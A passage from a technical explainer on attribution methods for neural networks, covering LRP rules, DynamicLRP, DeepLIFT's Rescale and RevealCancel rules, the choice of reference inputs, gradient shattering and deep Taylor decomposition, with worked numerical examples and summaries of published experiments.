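Pahde and colleagues also tested whether canonization improves explanations of four image classifiers. One measure was the average fall in the class score as they blurred regions of the image, starting with the most relevant. For DenseNet-121, with LRP-ε in the dense layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional ones, canonization raised this measure from 0.26 to 0.33. For ResNet-18, it stayed at 0.30. For EfficientNet-B0, it fell from 0.29 to 0.20 with a composite that used α = 2 and β = 1. Pahde and colleagues attribute the drop to that composite, although before canonization it had scored slightly better than the one with the z+ rule. So canonization makes explanations less dependent on how someone wrote the network, but it doesn't always make them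 more faithful.

Some implementations don't merge batch normalisation layers, but pass relevance through them unchanged or convert each one to a separate convolution. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) mentions the convolution option. A paper's heatmaps may therefore be hard to reproduce from its list of rules alone.

### Residual connections

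In ResNets and many later networks, a block's input skips past the block and is added to its output. LRP has to split the relevance arriving at this sum between the skip connection, with value h_s, and the block, with value h_m. LRP-0 would split it in proportion to the two values. If they are 4 and −3, their sum is 1, so the skip connection receives 4 times the relevance and the block receives −3 times. A network with many blocks repeats this split many times.

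Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, use absolute values instead:

R_s = |h_s| / (|h_s| + |h_m|) · R, and R_m = |h_m| / (|h_s| + |h_m|) · R.

The shares are now 4/7 and 3/7. These shares conserve relevance and cannot amplify it, but the block receives positive relevance even though it lowered the sum.

The rule was tested on ResNet-50 by inserting pixels in order of relevance, deleting them in the same order, and subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. On ImageNet, splitting relevance by absolute value scored 0.545 and splitting it evenly scored 0.517. Sending no relevance through skip connections that copy their input unchanged reduced the score to 0.510. The best competing method, Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late convolutional layer, scored 0.371.

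Much of the lead over Grad-CAM comes from rounding the finished heatmap to a few levels, a step outside LRP. Otsuki and colleagues added it because relevance otherwise concentrates too much in irrelevant regions. In a separate test, rounding raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510, and without it their method scored about the same as Grad-CAM. Rounding adds no information about the network, so the evidence for the splitting rule itself is the smaller gain of 0.028 over an even split. Their implementation took 40.7 milliseconds per image, including the forward pass, compared with 4.66 milliseconds for a prediction alone, so the theoretical estimate of one backward pass can understate how long real code takes.

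### Rules for operations instead of layers

Every new type of layer needs a rule, and libraries that work with whole layers have to be adapted to each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids this by defining rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. PyTorch records every operation of the forward pass in a computation graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP follows this graph backward, so it works without further code on any architecture built from the 47 operations.

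The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For an addition c = a + b, the derivatives are always 1, so PyTorch discards a and b. This is a problem for DynamicLRP, which needs both values because it divides relevance at an addition in proportion to |a| and |b|, as in the ResNet method.

When the inputs to an addition are no longer stored, DynamicLRP postpones dividing the relevance between them. It creates a placeholder, called a promise, with one branch for each missing value. Each branch continues down the graph, recording the operations it passes, until it reaches one whose output is still stored. It then recomputes the missing value by running the recorded operations forward from that output. Once both values are known, the algorithm divides the relevance and applies the postponed rules along each branch, down to where the search ended.

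Residual connections can stall this process. One branch finds its value and waits for the other, which is stuck at an operation that needs relevance from the first. DynamicLRP therefore lets branches search ahead of the normal order. Lee and colleagues prove that the running time still grows at the same rate as that of an ordinary backward pass, but memory use increases with the number of promises.

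*Always Keep Your Promises* checked coverage on 15 models, including ResNet-50, Llama 3.2, the speech recogniser Whisper and Mamba, a language model without attention. The rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations, and the abstract of the conference version gives 99.99%. Coverage means only that a rule exists for an operation. The paper measured the quality of the explanations on four models.

RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large answer questions by marking a passage in a text. The token with the highest relevance lay inside the model's chosen answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. Relevance therefore reaches the right place, but this test doesn't measure whether the method finds the surrounding words that led the model to its answer.

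The test for the two image classifiers compared removing the least relevant pixels first with removing the most relevant first. The score is the gap between the two curves, and larger is better. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP, a specialised set of transformer rules, at 1.46. It was faster (9.7 iterations a second against 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 gigabytes against 0.96). On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 against 1.69 for Zennit, but was slower and again used more memory.

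autoLRP, a PyTorch library released in 2026, also works on operations and leaves the model's code alone. It reports an error if any operation has no rule assigned, and one of its presets is a composite with the z+ rule for convolutions and LRP-ε elsewhere. Both tools save the work of rewriting a model, but someone still has to pick the rules. For the vision transformer, Lee and colleagues set γ to 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear layers, to imitate AttnLRP.

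### Tuning the rules against a measure

A composite allows many choices of rules, so the same prediction can have many explanations. Someone who expects a certain heatmap could adjust the rules until it appears. One way to address this is to choose the rules by a measure stated in advance. Pahde and colleagues, for example, divided the layers of VGG-13 into four groups and tried six values of γ from 0 to 10 in each, with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 settings.

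Some of the results support the usual composites. A high γ in the lowest layers improved faithfulness, localisation and the simplicity of the heatmap. The heatmap's sensitivity to the explained class depended mostly on γ in the dense layers. But the best overall setting was different for each measure, and these settings gave visibly different heatmaps. Tuning makes the choice of rules reproducible, but the user still has to decide which measure matters.

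*EVO-LRP* (2025) tunes each layer separately with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the parameters and keeps the best. Tuning LRP-ε mainly made the heatmaps sparser, with little gain in faithfulness. Tuning LRP-αβ gave a better balance of faithfulness, sparseness and stability.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies the same idea to models trained on the gene activity of individual cells. It selects the most faithful combination of rules for each architecture by masking highly ranked genes, and finds LRP more faithful than the other explanation methods on every architecture. Some of that lead may arise because the same evaluation was used to choose LRP's rules. For the STATE model, replacing AttnLRP with another transformer rule barely changed the ranking of genes, with a correlation of 0.999 when the rankings came from the same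 cells and 0.946 when they came from all cells.

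## DeepLIFT: explaining the difference from a reference input

DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's score for an input and its score for a reference, a comparison input that the user chooses, and divides it among the input features. Shrikumar and colleagues designed it to fix two faults of gradient × input, which misses features whose effect has saturated and produces attributions that jump at thresholds.

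Their example of saturation is the function

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i1 − i2)

with both inputs at 1. Their example of a threshold is y = max(0, x − 10).

### Contributions and multipliers

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the reference and once on the actual input. For a neuron with activation t, let t⁰ be its activation on the reference, and let Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT splits Δt into contributions C(x_i→t), one for each neuron x_i that feeds it, and these must satisfy

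Σ_i C(x_i→t) = Δt.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It corresponds to conservation in LRP, except that the total is a difference between two scores. Biases receive none of this difference because they are the same in both runs and cancel.

The multiplier is the contribution per unit of input difference:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx.

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change in the input, whereas a multiplier covers the whole distance from the reference. Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives. If the neurons x_i feed the neurons y_j, and these feed z, then

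m(x_i→z) = Σ_j m(x_i→y_j) · m(y_j→z).

This chain rule preserves summation-to-delta, so DeepLIFT needs only a local rule for each type of layer. One backward pass then gives every input's multiplier, and the relevance of input i is its multiplier times Δx_i.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule applies to weighted sums. An input x_i with weight w_i contributes w_i·Δx_i, so its multiplier is the weight. The rule preserves the effect of negative weights, and DeepLIFT avoids the z+ rule's tendency to highlight the same pixels for every class.

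The Rescale rule covers functions of a single number, such as the ReLU. The whole change in the output belongs to that one input, so the multiplier is

m = Δout / Δin.

On a graph of the function, this is the slope of the straight line from the reference point to the actual point, whereas the gradient is the slope at the actual point. When Δin is almost zero, dividing by it becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead.

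With a reference of zero, 1 − i1 − i2 in the saturated function falls from 1 to −1, and max(0, 1 − i1 − i2) falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and each input gets half of the output. In the threshold function at x = 11, the multiplier is 1/11, so the contribution is 11 × 1/11 = 1.

For the example network, take the reference (0, 1), which differs from the actual input (2, 1) only in x1. The two runs give:

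h1: total from 1 to 3, activation from 1 to 3, multiplier 1

h2: total from −3 to 1, activation from 0 to 1, multiplier 1/4

y: from 2 to 5, a difference of 3

The multiplier of x1 is 1·1·2 = 2 through h1 and 2·(1/4)·(−1) = −0.5 through h2, or 1.5 in total. Since x1 rose by 2, its contribution is the full 3. The gradient for x1 is 0, because at (2, 1) its effects through h1 and h2 cancel. But h2 stays off for the first three-quarters of x1's rise from 0 to 2, so over the whole rise it cancels only a quarter of x1's effect through h1.

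### RevealCancel: separating the signs

Rescale can still assign zero contribution to an input that affects the output. With the reference (0, 0), all activations in the reference run are zero, and the multipliers of h1 and h2 are both 1. Rescale assigns 0 to x1 and 5 to x2, even though setting x1 to zero would reduce the output from 5 to 2.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

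o = i1 − max(0, i1 − i2).

For inputs i1 = 3 and i2 = 2 and a reference of zero, Rescale assigns the whole output of 2 to i2, although the output would be zero if either input were zero. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, gives the same result.

Their RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately. Let s be the neuron's total on the reference, P the sum of the positive changes to it, and N the sum of the negative ones. If f is the activation function, the rule divides the neuron's change in activation into

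Δ⁺ = ½·[f(s + P) − f(s)] + ½·[f(s + P + N) − f(s + N)]

Δ⁻ = ½·[f(s + N) − f(s)] + ½·[f(s + P + N) − f(s + P)].

Each part is the average of the effects of adding these changes before and after the changes of opposite sign. The multipliers are Δ⁺/P for the positive changes and Δ⁻/N for the negative ones.

At h2 in the example, s is 0, P is the 4 from x1, and N is the −3 from x2:

Δ⁺ = ½·(4 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0) = 2.5

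Δ⁻ = ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(1 − 4) = −1.5

These add up to 1, the change in h2. Since h2 has a weight of −1 in the output, x1 gets −2.5 through it and x2 gets 1.5. Through h1 they get 4 and 2, as before, so the final relevances are 1.5 for x1 and 3.5 for x2. When the function returns the smaller of its two inputs, 3 and 2, RevealCancel assigns 1 to each input.

The rule is based on Shapley values, a concept from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input switches from its reference value to its actual value, taken over every order in which the inputs could switch. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of inputs that computing exact values is impractical for images, and DeepLIFT approximates them quickly.

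The two inputs in the example can switch in only two orders. If x1 switches first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 5. If x2 switches first, the output rises to 2 and then to 5. So x1 adds 0 or 3, and x2 adds 5 or 2. The averages are 1.5 and 3.5, the same as under RevealCancel. The match is exact because x1 alone makes up the positive part at h2, and x2 alone makes up the negative part. In a large network, many inputs share each part, so RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley values. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of methods for genetics, describes DeepLIFT's rules as matching Shapley values. That claim is too strong, especially for Rescale, which gives 0 and 5 here.

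A drawback of RevealCancel is that it can assign contributions to the inputs of a neuron that has no effect on the output. Suppose a ReLU with a reference total of zero receives 4 and −6. Its total is −2, so it stays off. Rescale assigns nothing to its inputs, but RevealCancel assigns them 2 and −2. If the inputs are only noise, RevealCancel passes that noise on to the heatmap.

### Tests on digits, DNA and brain scans

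Shrikumar and colleagues first compared the rules on a handwritten-digit classifier that was 99.2% accurate. They tried to turn one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its relevance for the target class from its relevance for the original class. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of the 784. On 1,000 images, they measured how much this raised the log-odds of the target class against the original one.

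RevealCancel found the most effective pixels, and using Rescale in some layers instead made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, so the researchers suggested that saturation and thresholds rarely cause problems on this dataset. DeepLIFT's advantage therefore came from separating positive and negative contributions rather than from fixing the two problems that had motivated the method.

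The other experiment used artificial DNA. Proteins that regulate genes attach to short patterns of letters called motifs. The researchers generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. A small convolutional network learned to make three predictions for each sequence: whether GATA1 was present, whether TAL1 was present, and whether both were.

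A good explanation should highlight TAL1 motifs when the question is about TAL1 or about both proteins, but not when it is about GATA1 alone. It should also give more relevance to closer matches. Gradient × input showed the threshold fault here. Its relevance rose suddenly once a match reached a certain strength and hardly increased beyond that, so some weak matches received too much relevance.

For the question about both proteins, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes scored a strong TAL1 match at zero or below even when both motifs were present, which RevealCancel never did. The researchers got the cleanest results by using RevealCancel in the dense layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers. They suspected that many convolutional neurons that stayed off had received only noise.

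The experiment relies on knowing which motifs are in the sequences, which doesn't quite show what the network learned from them. *inMOTIFin* (2025), which presents software for simulating DNA, checks this more directly by inserting motifs of the same two kinds into 1,000 shuffled genomic sequences and comparing the model's output before and after.

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, independently tested DeepLIFT. They trained networks to recognise from brain scans what a person was doing or feeling, such as moving a foot or feeling pain, and tested whether each method found the parts of the scan that the network needed. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP were generally more faithful than methods based on the plain gradient, but those methods' heatmaps agreed better with a standard statistical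 analysis of the same scans. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend DeepLIFT or LRP for understanding the model, and plain-gradient methods for studying the brain.

### How much the reference matters

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The answer can change which input looks most important, as the example network shows:

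| Reference | Output difference | Rescale (x1, x2) | RevealCancel (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 0, 5 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 1.5, 2.5 | 2.25, 1.75 |

An input that equals its reference value always gets zero relevance. This makes an all-black reference sensible for white digits on a black background. It is more doubtful for photographs, because a black object would get no relevance even if the network recognised it by its colour. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* suggests using the background colour or a blurred copy of the image as the reference. For text, where each word enters the network as a list of numbers, common references are a list of zeros or the numbers for the padding token used to fill up short texts.

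DNA usually enters a network as four numbers per position, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for the other three. A reference of all zeros would mean no letter at any position. In their simulation, Shrikumar and colleagues instead set each position of the reference to the overall frequencies of A, C, G and T, which were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. They also got sensible results by using several shuffled copies of each sequence as references and averaging the relevances.

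DeepSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, extends this averaging to many references. The averaged DeepLIFT relevances sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the references. The last row of the table shows these averages for two references.

The innsight paper gives an example with a network that predicts daily bicycle rentals. For one cold day, the network predicted 2,994 rentals. The average prediction for the reference days was 1,416 higher, so the relevances summed to −1,416. Low temperature was an important reason for the difference. Averaging makes the explanation less dependent on any single reference, but the user still has to choose the set of references. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to choose one.

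El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect of changing only the reference. Their neural networks detect attacks in records of computer traffic, which list features such as duration, packet counts and protocol. A common reference is a record of all zeros, but no real connection looks like that because it would have no protocol. They replaced it with a real training record near the network's decision boundary and kept the Rescale rule.

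Faithfulness rose only from 0.51 to 0.54 on average over four datasets. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured it by replacing the highest-ranked features with average values and correlating the relevances with the change in score. Stability rose much more. To measure it, they altered the records to mislead the neural network, corrected them to obey the rules of network traffic, and compared the explanations before and after. The similarity, which is 1 for explanations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from −0.023 to 0.452 on average over five strengths of attack.

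With the zero reference, the explanations before and after an attack had almost nothing in common. The real reference made them more stable, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Faithfulness rose only slightly, and there is no estimate of how much that gain varies between runs. A realistic reference is also not always an improvement. For integrated gradients, a similar reference and a modified path lowered faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.43.

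### DeepLIFT in genomics

DeepLIFT is especially common in genomics. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for better evaluation of explanations in this field, lists it among the most widely used attribution methods. Researchers train a network to predict a measurement from a DNA sequence, then use relevance to find the letters that most affect the prediction.

The model ChromBPNet, for example, predicts how accessible each stretch of DNA is to proteins. To explain a prediction, *ChromBPNet* shuffles the input sequence 20 times and averages the DeepLIFT relevances over these references. The shuffling preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs but breaks up the motifs. *UniChrom*, which applies DeepLIFT to a model of contacts between stretches of DNA, explains that this is meant to make differences in the prediction come from the motifs rather than the general composition of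 the sequence.

Twenty shuffled references have become a common choice. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* uses twenty and compares the stretches with high relevance to a database of known motifs. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* also uses twenty, to explain a new model that predicts the traces proteins leave on DNA. That model outputs a grid of numbers, but DeepLIFT explains one number at a time, so the paper sums the predictions over a region and explains the sum. Each explanation therefore depends on the region chosen.

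In *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, researchers applied DeepSHAP to ChromBPNet and a related model, BPNet. They then used TF-MoDISco, a program that groups similar stretches of high relevance into motifs. They obtained a motif for the protein Oct4 but excluded it, partly because it did not appear reliably across models trained on different portions of the data. Relevance describes what one trained network uses, and another network trained for the same task may use something else.

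### What current software computes

Many libraries do not offer RevealCancel, the rule that did best in the 2017 experiments. Captum, Meta's library for explaining PyTorch models, implements only Rescale, and its documentation still lists RevealCancel as planned for a later release. Captum uses a reference of all zeros unless the user supplies another. PyHealth, a library for medical models, applies Rescale to simple activation functions and ordinary gradients to everything else. The R package innsight offers both rules, with Rescale as the default. When a paper reports DeepLIFT results without naming the rule, they probably come from Rescale.

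Modern networks also contain operations that the original rules did not cover. When a network multiplies two changing quantities, for example, Captum assigns each one its own change times the average of the other's two values. If a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 4, the product rises from 2 to 12. The share of a is 2·3 = 6 and the share of b is 2·2 = 4, and together they equal the difference of 10.

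Max-pooling is harder because the largest activation may be in different places for the input and the reference. Captum assigns the whole difference between the two maxima to the position of the larger one. innsight can treat max-pooling as average-pooling instead.

Summation-to-delta provides a simple check for programming errors, since the relevances must add up to the difference between the two outputs. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide from the genomics library tangermeme, describes an error this check can catch. Software usually keeps a list of the nonlinear layers that need the Rescale rule. If a layer is missing from the list, the software treats it as linear and uses its ordinary gradient.

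The guide demonstrates this with a BPNet model that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds. With one layer missing from the list, the sum of the relevances was off by about 0.7 to 1.4. Adding the layer reduced the error to less than a millionth. For a strong motif, the incorrect heatmap had roughly the right shape, but its values were too high. For a weaker version of the motif, the incorrect heatmap highlighted letters that were no longer highlighted once the error was fixed.

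tangermeme warned about the error, but the version of Captum in the guide produced the same incorrect values without a warning. Captum's current code also handles common operations outside the listed layers, including multiplication and softmax, which should prevent some of these errors. Users of DNA models need to check the sum before one further step. Because each position holds exactly one letter, genomics software often adjusts the multipliers to account for the letters that are absent, and after this adjustment the relevances no longer have to add up to the difference.

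## How these methods relate to gradient × input

On the example network, LRP-0 and gradient × input both assign 0 to x1 and 5 to x2. The two methods agree on every ReLU network. The proof is short and also shows what the other rules change.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, R_k = a_k·c_k. The output neuron starts with its own logit as its relevance, so its factor is 1. Putting this into the LRP-0 rule gives

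R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / z_k) · a_k·c_k = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · c_k.

The relevance of neuron j therefore has the same form, a_j·c_j, with

c_j = Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · c_k.

When a ReLU neuron is active, its activation a_k equals its total z_k, so a_k / z_k is 1. When it is off, its activation is 0, so the ratio is 0. The derivative of the ReLU has the same two values, so the formula for c_j is the chain rule, and c_j is the derivative of the output with respect to a_j. At the input layer, the relevance x_i·c_i is therefore the input times the gradient.

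In the example network, the factors are 2 for h1 and −1 for h2. For the inputs they are

x1: 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0

x2: 1·2 + (−3)·(−1) = 5

Multiplying by the inputs, 2 and 1, gives relevances of 0 and 5.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gives a proof by induction like the one above. Both proofs require that z_k include the bias and that max-pooling send all relevance to the winning neuron. Nobody needs to run LRP-0 on such a network, because an ordinary gradient computation gives the same answer and never divides by a small total.

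The equivalence also shows what LRP-0 computes. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant, and LRP-0 returns the terms of that linear function. But Kindermans and colleagues point out that LRP-0 treats everything in the input as signal. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with added noise. Without noise, the LRP-0 heatmaps were crisp, partly because the background pixels were zero and so could not receive relevance. As the noise increased, the heatmaps got worse, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. Some of the sharpness of a gradient × input heatmap therefore comes from the image rather than the network.

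### Backpropagation with a different slope

The ratio a_k / z_k equals the derivative only for the ReLU and a few similar functions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, used this to describe several methods with one formula. For an activation function f, each method computes

c_j = Σ_k w_jk · g(z_k) · c_k

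and differs from ordinary backpropagation only in the function g that replaces the derivative. Below, z⁰ and x⁰ are the values of z and x on the reference input.

| Method | g(z) | Final factor multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | x |
| LRP-ε, negligible ε | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | x − x⁰ |

A programmer can implement LRP-ε or Rescale in a few lines of code by overriding the derivative of the activation function. Researchers use similar modified gradients to score components inside language models.

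The second row holds only if ε is negligible, because a larger ε makes g less than 1 even for an active ReLU.

Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-ε equals gradient × input if all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. They also show that LRP-ε equals Rescale if the network has no biases, the reference is zero and f(0) = 0, because every neuron then has a reference value of zero. The example network meets both sets of conditions when the reference is (0, 0), so all three methods give 0 and 5. If the network has a bias, Rescale can differ from the other two. In the threshold example, max(0, x − 10) at x = 11, LRP-0 and gradient × input both assign 11, while Rescale assigns 1.

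The methods can also differ because of the activation function. Consider a neuron that computes tanh(x) for a single input x = 2. Its output is 0.96, but the slope there is only 0.07, so gradient × input assigns 2 · 0.07 = 0.14. LRP-0 instead multiplies the input by 0.96/2 = 0.48, the average slope between 0 and 2, and assigns the full 0.96. Rescale with a zero reference does the same. LRP-0 therefore shares the gradient's saturation problem in ReLU networks, but not at a single tanh neuron.

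LRP fares worse in this comparison when the activation function is a sigmoid. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so f(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, while the true slope at both points is about 0.25. A tiny change in z can therefore reverse the sign of a very large relevance. Rescale avoids this because it subtracts f(z⁰) from f(z) before dividing. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful heatmaps with the sigmoid and with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that is also above zero at z = 0. The relevance was concentrated on a few pixels.

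### Comparing the methods with sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues introduced a property called sensitivity-n to compare the methods in practice. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their relevances add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is DeepLIFT's summation-to-delta property with a zero reference.

No method can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is linear. In the example network, sensitivity-1 requires relevances of 3 and 5, the drops from removing each input alone. These add up to 8, but sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 5.

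The researchers therefore measured how close each method comes. For each set size n, from one feature to about 80% of them, they drew 100 random sets of features from an input and correlated the summed relevances with the changes in output. They then averaged the correlation over 1,000 inputs. They also tested occlusion, which removes one feature at a time.

The models covered a wide range:

- two kinds of digit classifier, each with four activation functions, with accuracies from 97.9% to 99.1%
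- a small image classifier with 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs
- Inception V3, a deep image classifier, with 95.9% accuracy on the test images
- two classifiers of film reviews, both with 87.3% accuracy

Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. For larger sets, the researchers recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave very similar results, so DeepLIFT is usually a good, faster substitute. The exception was a recurrent network for film reviews, which multiplies activations together, and this version of DeepLIFT doesn't handle multiplication. The other review classifier was a very shallow, nearly linear network in which each word added to the score independently of the others. On that network, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum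 for almost every n.

On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, and their heatmaps were noisy. A method that works well on a small digit classifier may therefore be of little help in understanding a deep network.

One weakness of the test is that it removes pixels by setting them to zero. The researchers had scaled the digit images so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, so a pixel set to zero turned grey, even if it was part of the background. The scores therefore reflect the effect of adding grey dots as much as removing something.

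### Gradient shattering

The noise on deep networks has a known source. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, but its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. In the example network with x2 = 1, h2 switches on when x1 passes 1.5. The output is 4.98 at x1 = 1.49 and 5.00 at x1 = 1.51, but the relevances (for x1 and x2) under LRP-0 change completely:

| Rule | x1 = 1.49 | x1 = 1.51 |
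|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (gradient × input) | 2.98, 2.00 | 0, 5.00 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.98, 2.00 | 2.99, 2.01 |
| z+ rule | 2.98, 2.00 | 3.01, 1.99 |

A deep network has many such boundaries. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied their combined effect in networks with a single input, a single output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They set the weights at random and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

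The gradient is the sum, over all paths through active neurons, of the product of the weights along each path. With random weights, the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. If each input activates half the neurons in a layer and a quarter are active for both, then half of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other, so each layer halves the correlation. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, which is less than 0.001 for ten layers.

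Skip connections make the correlation fall more slowly. In ResNets with batch normalisation, it falls roughly as 1/√L. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each block's output by 0.1 before adding it to the skip connection.

These results apply to networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, but it doesn't remove it. Samek and colleagues fed a trained VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score, so an explanation based on the gradient would flicker from frame to frame.

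### How other rules smooth the gradient

One remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Samek and colleagues show that LRP-γ also smooths the gradient, but needs only one backward pass. Its factors follow

c_j = Σ_k (w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) · (a_k / z̃_k) · c_k,

where z̃_k is the neuron's total computed with the enlarged positive weights. In the example, h2 has an activation of only 0.02 at x1 = 1.51. Under LRP-0 the ratio a_k / z_k has already jumped from 0 to 1. Under LRP-γ with γ = 1, z̃_k is 3.04, so the ratio is only 0.007 and grows gradually as h2 becomes more active. The relevances in the table therefore barely move.

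*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* measures this kind of stability by adding slight noise to images and correlating the explanations before and after.

For a network trained to give stable explanations, the 2020 paper reports correlations of 0.73 for the gradient, 0.76 for gradient × input and 0.98 for LRP. LRP was also noticeably more stable than gradient × input on an ordinary ReLU network, where LRP-0 and gradient × input are equivalent, so the rule cannot have been LRP-0. These correlations measure only stability, so a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would score 1.

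### Whether the noise is an error

Smoothing makes sense if the noise hides what the network is doing, but if the network really does depend on scattered pixels, smoothing hides that dependence. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) complain in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that existing methods relied on explanations of the noise that nobody had rigorously tested. They attribute the noise to networks failing to filter out irrelevant features, which pass through the ReLUs and give the background a nonzero gradient.

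To test whether noisy gradients can be misleading, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch contained no information about the class, yet the trained network's gradient there was not zero. They conclude that gradient heatmaps can be untruthful. But a nonzero gradient means that changing the patch would change the score. The gradient correctly reflects the network's response to the patch, even though the patch is irrelevant to the task.

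Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, also trace the noise to the network itself, because ReLUs create sharp transitions. They use a heatmap's average spatial frequency to measure how finely it varies from pixel to pixel. On a ReLU network for photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.390, DeepLIFT and LRP both scored 0.394, and SmoothGrad scored 0.286. They count any difference from the gradient's score as a loss of faithfulness, so by this measure SmoothGrad makes heatmaps cleaner but less faithful.

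They propose smoothing the network instead. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus before training lowered the gradient's own score to 0.202, although smoother networks were less accurate when trained for longer. Network depth made little difference to the measure. This does not necessarily contradict the work on shattering, because the measure compares neighbouring pixels in one heatmap, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs.

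The measure is also circular, because the plain gradient gets a perfect faithfulness score by definition. The gradient is faithful to the effect of very small input changes, but dividing the model's whole output among its inputs is a different task.

LRP-0 has an exact justification because its relevance scores are the terms of a linear function, but in a deep network that function can change completely between two nearly identical images. The smoother LRP rules avoid this problem, but the justification no longer applies to them. This is a practical risk, since Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that many methods that depart from the gradient, though not DeepLIFT, largely ignore the network's later layers. Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to provide the missing justification, but *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) proves that it can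 reduce to gradient × input if the points around which it expands each neuron's relevance stay constant.

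## Deep Taylor decomposition as a theory of the rules

Deep Taylor decomposition derives propagation rules from the first-order Taylor expansion of a function f around a chosen point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i g_i·(x_i − x̃_i),

where g_i is the derivative of f with respect to input i at x̃. If f(x̃) is zero, x̃ is a root point, and the terms of the sum are the relevances of the inputs. An input gets relevance if its value differs from its value at the root point and f reacts to it there.

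In an example from Montavon and colleagues, a good root point for a photograph of a building is the same photograph with the building blurred out. The trees and sky are identical in both, so they get no relevance.

### Expanding the whole network at once

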